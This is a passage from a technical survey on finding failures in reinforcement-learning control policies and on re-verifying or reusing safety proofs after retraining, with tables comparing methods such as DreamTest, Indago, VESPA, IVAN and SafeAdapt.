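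The replay results suggest that exact failures are less likely to recur in later versions. Replaying old humanoid failures took 10,000 runs to find a new one, while the predictor took 33. One of the five humanoid policies succeeded from every starting state where it had failed during training.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *DreamTest*. They took starting conditions from the training logs of three policies and reran each final policy from them. One policy parked a car, one kept a humanoid upright and one drove a small car around a track. The ranking score in the table is the chance that their predictor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen pass, so guessing would give 0.5. The share in the second column is calculated from their failure rates.

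| Task | Recorded failures that the final policy passed | Ranking score, recorded outcomes | Ranking score, final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | about 60% | 0.832 | 0.817 |
| Humanoid | about 59% | 0.806 | 0.802 |
| Driving | about 38% | 0.830 | 0.829 |

More than half of the recorded failures disappeared on two of the tasks, yet the ranking hardly got worse. New failures also appeared. The final humanoid policy fell over when started from 406 states that had led to a pass in the log. Chance explains some of these changes, since exploration during training is random and a single run from a starting state may not be typical.

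The ranking probably lasts because some starts, such as a track with sharp bends, are hard for any version of the policy. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that difficulty alone is a useful guide. Their method uses no information about how the policy behaves. A person states which starts should be hardest, and the program tests those first while spreading the remaining tests widely. On four policies that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests, random testing needed 2.4 to 7.8 times as many tests as this method to find the first failure.

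Jumping World has less of this shared difficulty, and a predictor trained on failures around update 440 would probably have given a low rank to the cell that was worst at update 500. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

An adversary can also act throughout a run, but a fixed list of moves that traps one agent may be useless if the agent starts somewhere else or moves faster. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, instead trained adversaries that react to what the tested agent does. Without retraining, these adversaries could still make driving agents fail after the agents had changed.

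### Newer search methods

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, kept the predictor and improved the search. Their tool, Indago, alters a starting state step by step to raise its predicted risk, using the predictor's gradient to decide which part to change. This approach, called search-based testing, treats finding failures as an optimization problem. In 100 tests per task, the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues found 13 failures in parking, 1 on a humanoid and 5 in driving. Indago's most successful version found 27, 4 and 42.

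The sampling method did much worse on this humanoid than a 3,100-fold reduction would suggest. The training log held only 6,965 runs, compared with the 200,000 that Uesato and colleagues used, and the predictor was simpler. After some extra training, the policies handled every start the methods had found, so these failures were avoidable.

A search scored by the number of failures it finds can score well by finding the same one repeatedly. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) therefore made variety a second goal of the search and found up to 83% more distinct failures than Indago in driving and 40% more in parking. Xu and colleagues exclude exact copies of recorded failures from their counts. In one of their driving experiments, an average of 36.8 out of 50 tests failed, but 33 of those were copies.

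DreamTest, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, also changes the predictor. From the steps recorded in training, it learns a model of how the policy and its environment behave together. It then simulates several runs from a new start inside this model and combines the predicted failures, weighted by the probability that the run ends at each step. The average numbers of new failures in 50 tests were:

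| Task | Best combination with an earlier predictor | Best combination with DreamTest |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Driving | 6.8 | 12.2 |

The humanoid difference is small enough to be chance. In parking and driving, random testing found fewer than one new failure per 50 tests.

A guided search can also do worse than random testing if the signal guiding it is uninformative. On a version of the CartPole task, Lin and colleagues tried two methods that look for starts with low rewards. These needed more than 2,100 tests on average to find a failure, while random testing needed 492. Every successful run on this task earns the same reward, so the rewards don't show which successes were close to failing.

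### When the search finds nothing

If a policy passes n random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300,000 passes, for example, the limit is 1 in 100,000. A guided search that finds no failures doesn't support such a limit, because its starts are not a fair sample of ordinary ones. If half of 10,000 tests used ordinary starts, only those 5,000 count, and the limit is 3/5,000.

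A search that finds no failure therefore proves nothing about the starts it didn't try. The predictor may have ranked a dangerous region too low, or the policy may have a weakness that its earlier versions didn't. Adversarial starting states can exist even if the true failure rate is one in a million.

The experiments with these predictors also don't test whether a predictor trained on one run would correctly rank starting states for a policy trained with another seed. Within a single run, a developer who continues training can use the old predictor to choose the next tests, but has to run them on the new snapshot.

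## Retraining from counterexamples, and when a proof can be reused

A developer who has found states from which a policy fails can continue its training from those states. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does this in a loop in which a verifier finds the states, training episodes start there, and the verifier then checks the changed policy. Each round changes the policy, so the previous verification result becomes out of date. Reusing part of the old proof, if possible, would save a lot of work.

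### Policies that are decision trees

The policies in VESPA are decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree of depth 7 applies up to seven tests to the current state, such as whether the pole's angle is above a certain value, and ends at a leaf that holds one action. The tests divide the set of states into boxes, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in a box. König and colleagues trained the trees with PPO.

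This structure makes closed-loop verification easier. The verifier starts with the whole set of permitted starting states and splits it according to the tree's tests. It then moves each piece one step forward under the action the tree assigns to it, and repeats this for 200 steps. As with the racing car, the computed sets are slightly too large, so an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm.

König and colleagues used two standard tasks. In CartPole, the pole must stay within 12° of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 200 steps. In a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, a policy counts as safe if the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

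### From a violation back to a starting state

Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. Verify the policy. If the verdict is "safe", stop.
2. Take each set of states that violates the property and trace it back along the recorded actions, by 10 steps in CartPole and by all 200 in Mountain Car.
3. Train the tree for another 100,000 steps. With probability p = 0.5, an episode starts in one of the traced-back regions, and otherwise it has an ordinary start.
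4. Verify the new tree. Keep it if the proof covers at least as many steps as before (CartPole) or a larger share of the starting positions (Mountain Car). Otherwise, go back to the old tree and train it again with another seed.

It makes sense to train from states ten steps before the violation, where a better policy may still be able to catch the pole. Training from the violation itself would be useless, because the pole has already tipped too far. König and colleagues describe the traced-back regions as places from which a violation is inevitable, but they mean inevitable under the current policy.

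Every region gets an equal share of the episodes, regardless of its size. With 20 regions and p = 0.5, each supplies 2.5% of the starts. Ordinary training might never reach a small region. König and colleagues found one CartPole tree, made by a different method, that failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A round of training fits about 500 full episodes, so at that rate it would have about a 0.006% chance of including a bad start. The other half of the episodes use ordinary starts so that the policy doesn't forget how to handle them.

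### How much the counterexamples helped

For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same loop with p = 0, so every episode had an ordinary start. They still used the verifier to choose which trees to keep.

| | CartPole | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 48 | 60 |
| Proved before the loop | 63.8 steps | 55.7% of starts |
| Proved after, with counterexamples | at least 92.7 steps | 99.6% of starts |
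| Proved after, without them | at least 85.2 steps | 99.2% of starts |
| Runs with a complete proof, with / without | 0 / 0 | 53 / 46 |
| Average return before | 496 | 84 |
| Average return after, with / without | 423 / 477 | 92 / 92 |

In Mountain Car, most of the improvement came without counterexamples. Both versions reached a complete proof in 42 of the 60 pairs of runs, only the version with counterexamples did in 11, and only the version without them did in 4. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. Counterexamples saved some training. In the 42 pairs where both versions succeeded, training took an average of 2.2 rounds with counterexamples and 2.7 without.

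The evidence from CartPole is stronger. Policies trained with counterexamples reached an average of 85.1 proved steps after two rounds, while those trained without them took ten rounds to reach it. After three rounds, the policy trained with counterexamples was ahead in 26 of 48 pairs and behind in 5.

But no CartPole run ended with a proof for all 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, the verifier ran out of memory first. The number of proved steps also depends on how much larger the computed sets are than the real ones. For several untouched policies, König and colleagues divided the starting states behind the first reported violation into 16 pieces. In 16 of 21 cases, every piece passed the step at which the verifier had reported the violation, so those reports were false alarms. Part of the rise from 64 to 93 steps may therefore come from trees that are easier to verify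 but no safer. False alarms are rare in Mountain Car, where 98.6% of the starting regions without a proof contained a real failure.

### Training from the edge of the safe region

An earlier method also starts training from dangerous states, but it finds them differently. In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) studied neural networks that steer a simulated car along a track. They trained a second network, B, as a barrier function. B should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and it should increase over time wherever it equals zero. If these conditions hold, a car that starts where B is positive can never reach a state where B is negative.

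An almost-barrier function may break the last condition on a small part of the boundary. Qin and colleagues certified 99.05% of the boundary for a simple car model, 86.4% for a model in which the tyres can slip, and 91.14% in the racing simulator TORCS. They estimated the car's motion from simulated samples, so these figures depend on the estimates being accurate.

They reached this result by adding violating states to the training data and retraining, for 50 to 587 rounds. This changed only the barrier, not the driving policy. In a separate experiment, they trained a policy with PPO, built a barrier after 150 updates and from then on started some episodes at boundary states. The reward improved faster than with ordinary PPO, but they did not report a new certificate for the resulting policy. The old barrier can't certify the new policy, because whether B increases at a given state depends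 on how the policy steers there. VESPA addresses this in its final step by verifying the changed policy.

### Repairing one region and opening another

Any such repair may cause failures elsewhere. Training from counterexamples deliberately changes the policy's behaviour in one region, but in a neural network the same weights also determine the output everywhere else. In Jumping World, the unsafe region moved across the grid even during ordinary training.

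VESPA deals with this by verifying the repaired policy again from the whole set of starting states. If the repair has created a new violation within the 200 steps, the verifier can't return "safe". Only the final proof rules out new failures, so intermediate policies may still have them. For example, Mountain Car's range of starts is divided into 16,384 pieces, and the loop would accept a tree that fixes 3,000 of them and breaks 1,000.

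Verification also doesn't guarantee that the retraining loop will succeed. Seven of the 60 Mountain Car runs still had no complete proof after five rounds. And a proof covers only the stated property, so performance can get worse in other ways. The CartPole policies lost return during the repair, probably because training episodes stopped at step 200 while the return is measured over up to 500 steps.

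Verifying from scratch every time is practical for these trees, taking a median of 23 seconds for Mountain Car and three minutes for CartPole. For the racing car's neural networks, a single proof took more than 50 hours of computing, so a loop of ten rounds is unattractive unless each round can reuse work from the one before.

### A margin that survives small changes

Prebet and colleagues' proof about a car's motion remains valid after retraining because it doesn't involve the network's weights. The check of the network depends on those weights, but it can still cover a changed network if the original passed with some margin.

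Suppose a verifier has proved that network N never chooses an unsafe action u on a certain set of inputs, and further training turns N into N′. Let s_a(x) be the score that N gives action a on input x, and s′_a(x) the score that N′ gives it. Let b be N's best alternative to u on that input. N′ is also safe on the whole set if two conditions hold for every x in it:

1. No score has changed by more than δ, so |s′_a(x) − s_a(x)| ≤ δ for every action a.
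2. The unsafe action was more than 2δ behind, so s_u(x) < s_b(x) − 2δ.

At worst, the unsafe score has risen by δ and the alternative's score has fallen by δ. This gives

s′_u(x) ≤ s_u(x) + δ < s_b(x) − δ ≤ s′_b(x),

so N′ still prefers b to u.

For example, if N scores the unsafe action 1.2 and the best alternative 2.0, the margin is 0.8. With δ = 0.3, N′ scores the unsafe action at most 1.5 and the alternative at least 1.7, so it still doesn't choose the unsafe action. With δ = 0.5, those scores could be 1.7 and 1.5, and N′ might choose the unsafe action.

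An ordinary UNSAT result isn't enough for this, because it shows only that the unsafe action is never chosen, and the margin may be tiny. The developer has to build the margin into the property by counting an input as a violation whenever the unsafe action's score comes within 2δ of the best alternative's.

When the property limits a single output, only the change in that output matters, so a margin of δ is enough. In the interval example from Corsi and colleagues, the proved maximum is 9 and the limit is 10. If N′ never differs from N by more than 1 on those inputs, its output is at most 10, and the old proof still applies. If the difference can reach 1.5, the output might be as high as 10.5, so the old proof doesn't show that N′ stays within the limit.

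The toy networks A and B show why δ is hard to establish. For distances from 0 to 0.1, A's highest output is −0.1 and the limit is 0, so A's proof covers every network whose output stays within 0.1 of A's on that range. B's output differs from A's by 0.4 at a distance of 0.05, so the proof doesn't cover B. But the two networks give the same outputs in ordinary runs, so a developer who estimated δ from test runs would wrongly conclude that B is safe. The developer has to prove the bound, because it must also hold on inputs that neither policy reaches in ordinary runs.

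A network that fails the condition can still be safe. If B's spike pointed down instead of up, B would still differ from A by 0.4 but would always stop in time.

### Proving how far two networks differ

The simplest way to bound the difference between two networks' outputs is to bound each output separately and subtract. This gives very loose bounds. If both outputs lie between −5 and 9, the method can only show that they differ by at most 14, even if the networks are identical.

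Differential verification tracks the difference between two networks' values through the layers. Suppose training changes a weight from 2 to 2.01, and the input to that weight lies between 0 and 1. The old and new products differ by 0.01 times the input, so by at most 0.01. Bounding each product separately gives ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.01, which show only that the products differ by at most 2.01.

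*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced this approach. It bounds the difference between each neuron in one network and its counterpart in the other, layer by layer, through to the output. *NeuroDiff* (2020) made the calculation work for larger networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) compared the differential method with a simpler one at proving that networks still give equivalent answers after pruning, which removes some of their weights. Both methods solved 199 problems, the differential method alone solved another 37, and the simpler method alone solved 1.

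For the simplest kind of update, a change to the last layer only, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the permitted change. For a single output with a proved margin m, the old proof's case splits still work if the size of the weight change is at most m/η. Here η is the greatest possible length of the vector that enters the last layer, and the size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight. If m is 1 and η is 50, the limit is 0.02. If the change is spread evenly over 64 weights, each can move by up to 0.0025.

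Reinforcement learning usually changes every layer of the network, and later layers can magnify differences from earlier ones. The changes that Schaul and colleagues measured in Atari agents suggest that even a single update may be too much for a proof to be reused if its margin is thin.

### Why the margin seldom helps between seeds

Neurons in two networks trained from different seeds don't match up by position. The fifth neuron in a layer may respond to an obstacle on the left in one network and to the target's distance in the other. A tool that compares neurons pair by pair would therefore compute a large difference even if the second network were just the first with its neurons reordered.

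The disagreement measure of Amir, Maayan and colleagues does not require matching neurons between the two networks, but it involves checking both networks at once, which is a larger problem than verifying the second network alone. Anyone who only wants to know whether the second network is safe might as well verify it directly.

In many cases, a proof also cannot be reused because the other policy violates the property. Most of the PPO policies for the simpler wheeled robot violated a collision property, so no valid bound could extend a proof to them from a policy that satisfied it.

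### Using an old proof as a guide

When the margin is too small or δ has no known bound, the new network needs its own proof, but the old proof can still make the search faster. A verifier that splits a problem into cases, one ReLU at a time, produces a tree of splits. Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, which starts the new verification from the old tree after removing the splits that had helped little. In their small worked example, this reduces the number of bound calculations from nine for a fresh proof to three.

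On networks whose weights had been rounded to save memory, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. In the best single case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The researchers then changed every weight by a random amount of up to 2%, 5% or 10%. Values below 1 in the table mean that reusing the old tree made verification slower.

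| Image classifier | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65× | 1.57× | 0.87× |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97× | 0.57× | 0.57× |
| Photographs, standard | 1.29× | 1.09× | 0.69× |
| Photographs, wide | 1.42× | 1.08× | 0.96× |
| Photographs, deep | 1.32× | 1.06× | 1.05× |

A bad guide slows verification but never makes the answer wrong, because IVAN checks every case with the new weights. This also means that no result has transferred without a new proof. Ugare and colleagues note that even the 2% change is larger overall than the changes rounding, pruning or fine-tuning typically cause. They did not test successive snapshots of a reinforcement-learning policy, so the time saved in a loop like VESPA's is unknown. Policies trained from two different seeds would differ by far more than 10%, and at 10% the old tree already slows verification on four of the five networks.

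Other tools reuse different parts of the old search. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a solver that checks whether each old case still holds and solves again only those that don't. If the old network had a counterexample, the solver first searches the case that contained it. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (2025), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, describes a tool that uses the old tree to rank cases by how likely they are to contain a violation. On 1,445 problems, the tool clearly outperformed IVAN when a counterexample existed and performed about as well when the property held. It would therefore suit a repair loop, where every policy except the last fails.

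The kind of change matters as well as its size. In *MUC-G4* (2025), a large share of the contradictions that the solver had found in the original network also held after rounding. Fewer held after pruning, and the search required more computation.

The newest methods mostly save time when one unchanged network is checked many times. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that records combinations of ReLU states it has ruled out, then skips them in narrower questions about the same network. On 491 problems from a loop that trains a docking spacecraft's safety certificate by retraining it on counterexamples, this cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The method's guarantee requires an unchanged network, so the records help while the verifier divides up one problem but are no longer valid once the certificate's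 weights change.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied the reuse of proofs through templates. A template is a range of values at a middle layer for which the rest of the network provably gives a safe output. If a new verification query leads only to values inside a template, the verifier can stop at that layer. They found that templates sometimes make verification slower. When different queries leave different ReLUs undecided, a template wide enough to cover them all is usually too imprecise to prove anything. Their tool predicts when templates will help, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

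### Proving a whole range of weights

A developer can also prove the property in advance for every network whose weights lie within a certain range. Network A computes w · d + c, with w = 1 and c = −0.2. If w and c may each change by up to α, the output for distances up to 0.1 is at most 0.1 · (1 + α) − 0.2 + α, or −0.1 + 1.1α. This is zero or less when α is at most about 0.09. A single proof therefore covers every network of this form with w between 0.91 and 1.09 and c between −0.29 and −0.11.

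*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proposed using ranges of weights in this way, and noted that wider ranges tolerate larger updates but loosen the bounds. In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin look for the largest region of weights they can certify, then move any update that leaves the region back into it. The guarantee holds whatever data or algorithm produced the update.

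*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this to reinforcement learning. The method starts with a safe policy and lists every state in which some action is unsafe. It then computes how far each weight can move while the policy still prefers a safe action in all of those states. During training on a new task, it clips every weight to its permitted range after each PPO update.

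One test used Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice. The policies learned one arrangement of holes and then another, and the table shows how they performed afterwards. Elastic weight consolidation is a standard method that penalizes changes to important weights without forbidding them.

| Training on the second lake | Safe runs on the first lake | Success on the second lake |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted PPO | 10% | 100% |
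| Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

The proof covers only the first lake, so the policy can still learn dangerous actions on the second. The policy's input also identified the lake it was on, which makes it easier to keep the old behaviour while learning the new. On larger grids, SafeAdapt still had a perfect safety record on the first lake, but its performance on the second dropped modestly at 8 by 8 cells.

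The method needs a complete list of dangerous states, so it works only when there are finitely many. A wheeled robot with 15 continuous distance readings has no such list, although a verifier might be able to bound the outputs over ranges of inputs and weights together. The certified range of weights may also not contain a good policy for the new task. Because the range is centred on one network's weights, a network trained from another seed would almost certainly fall outside it.
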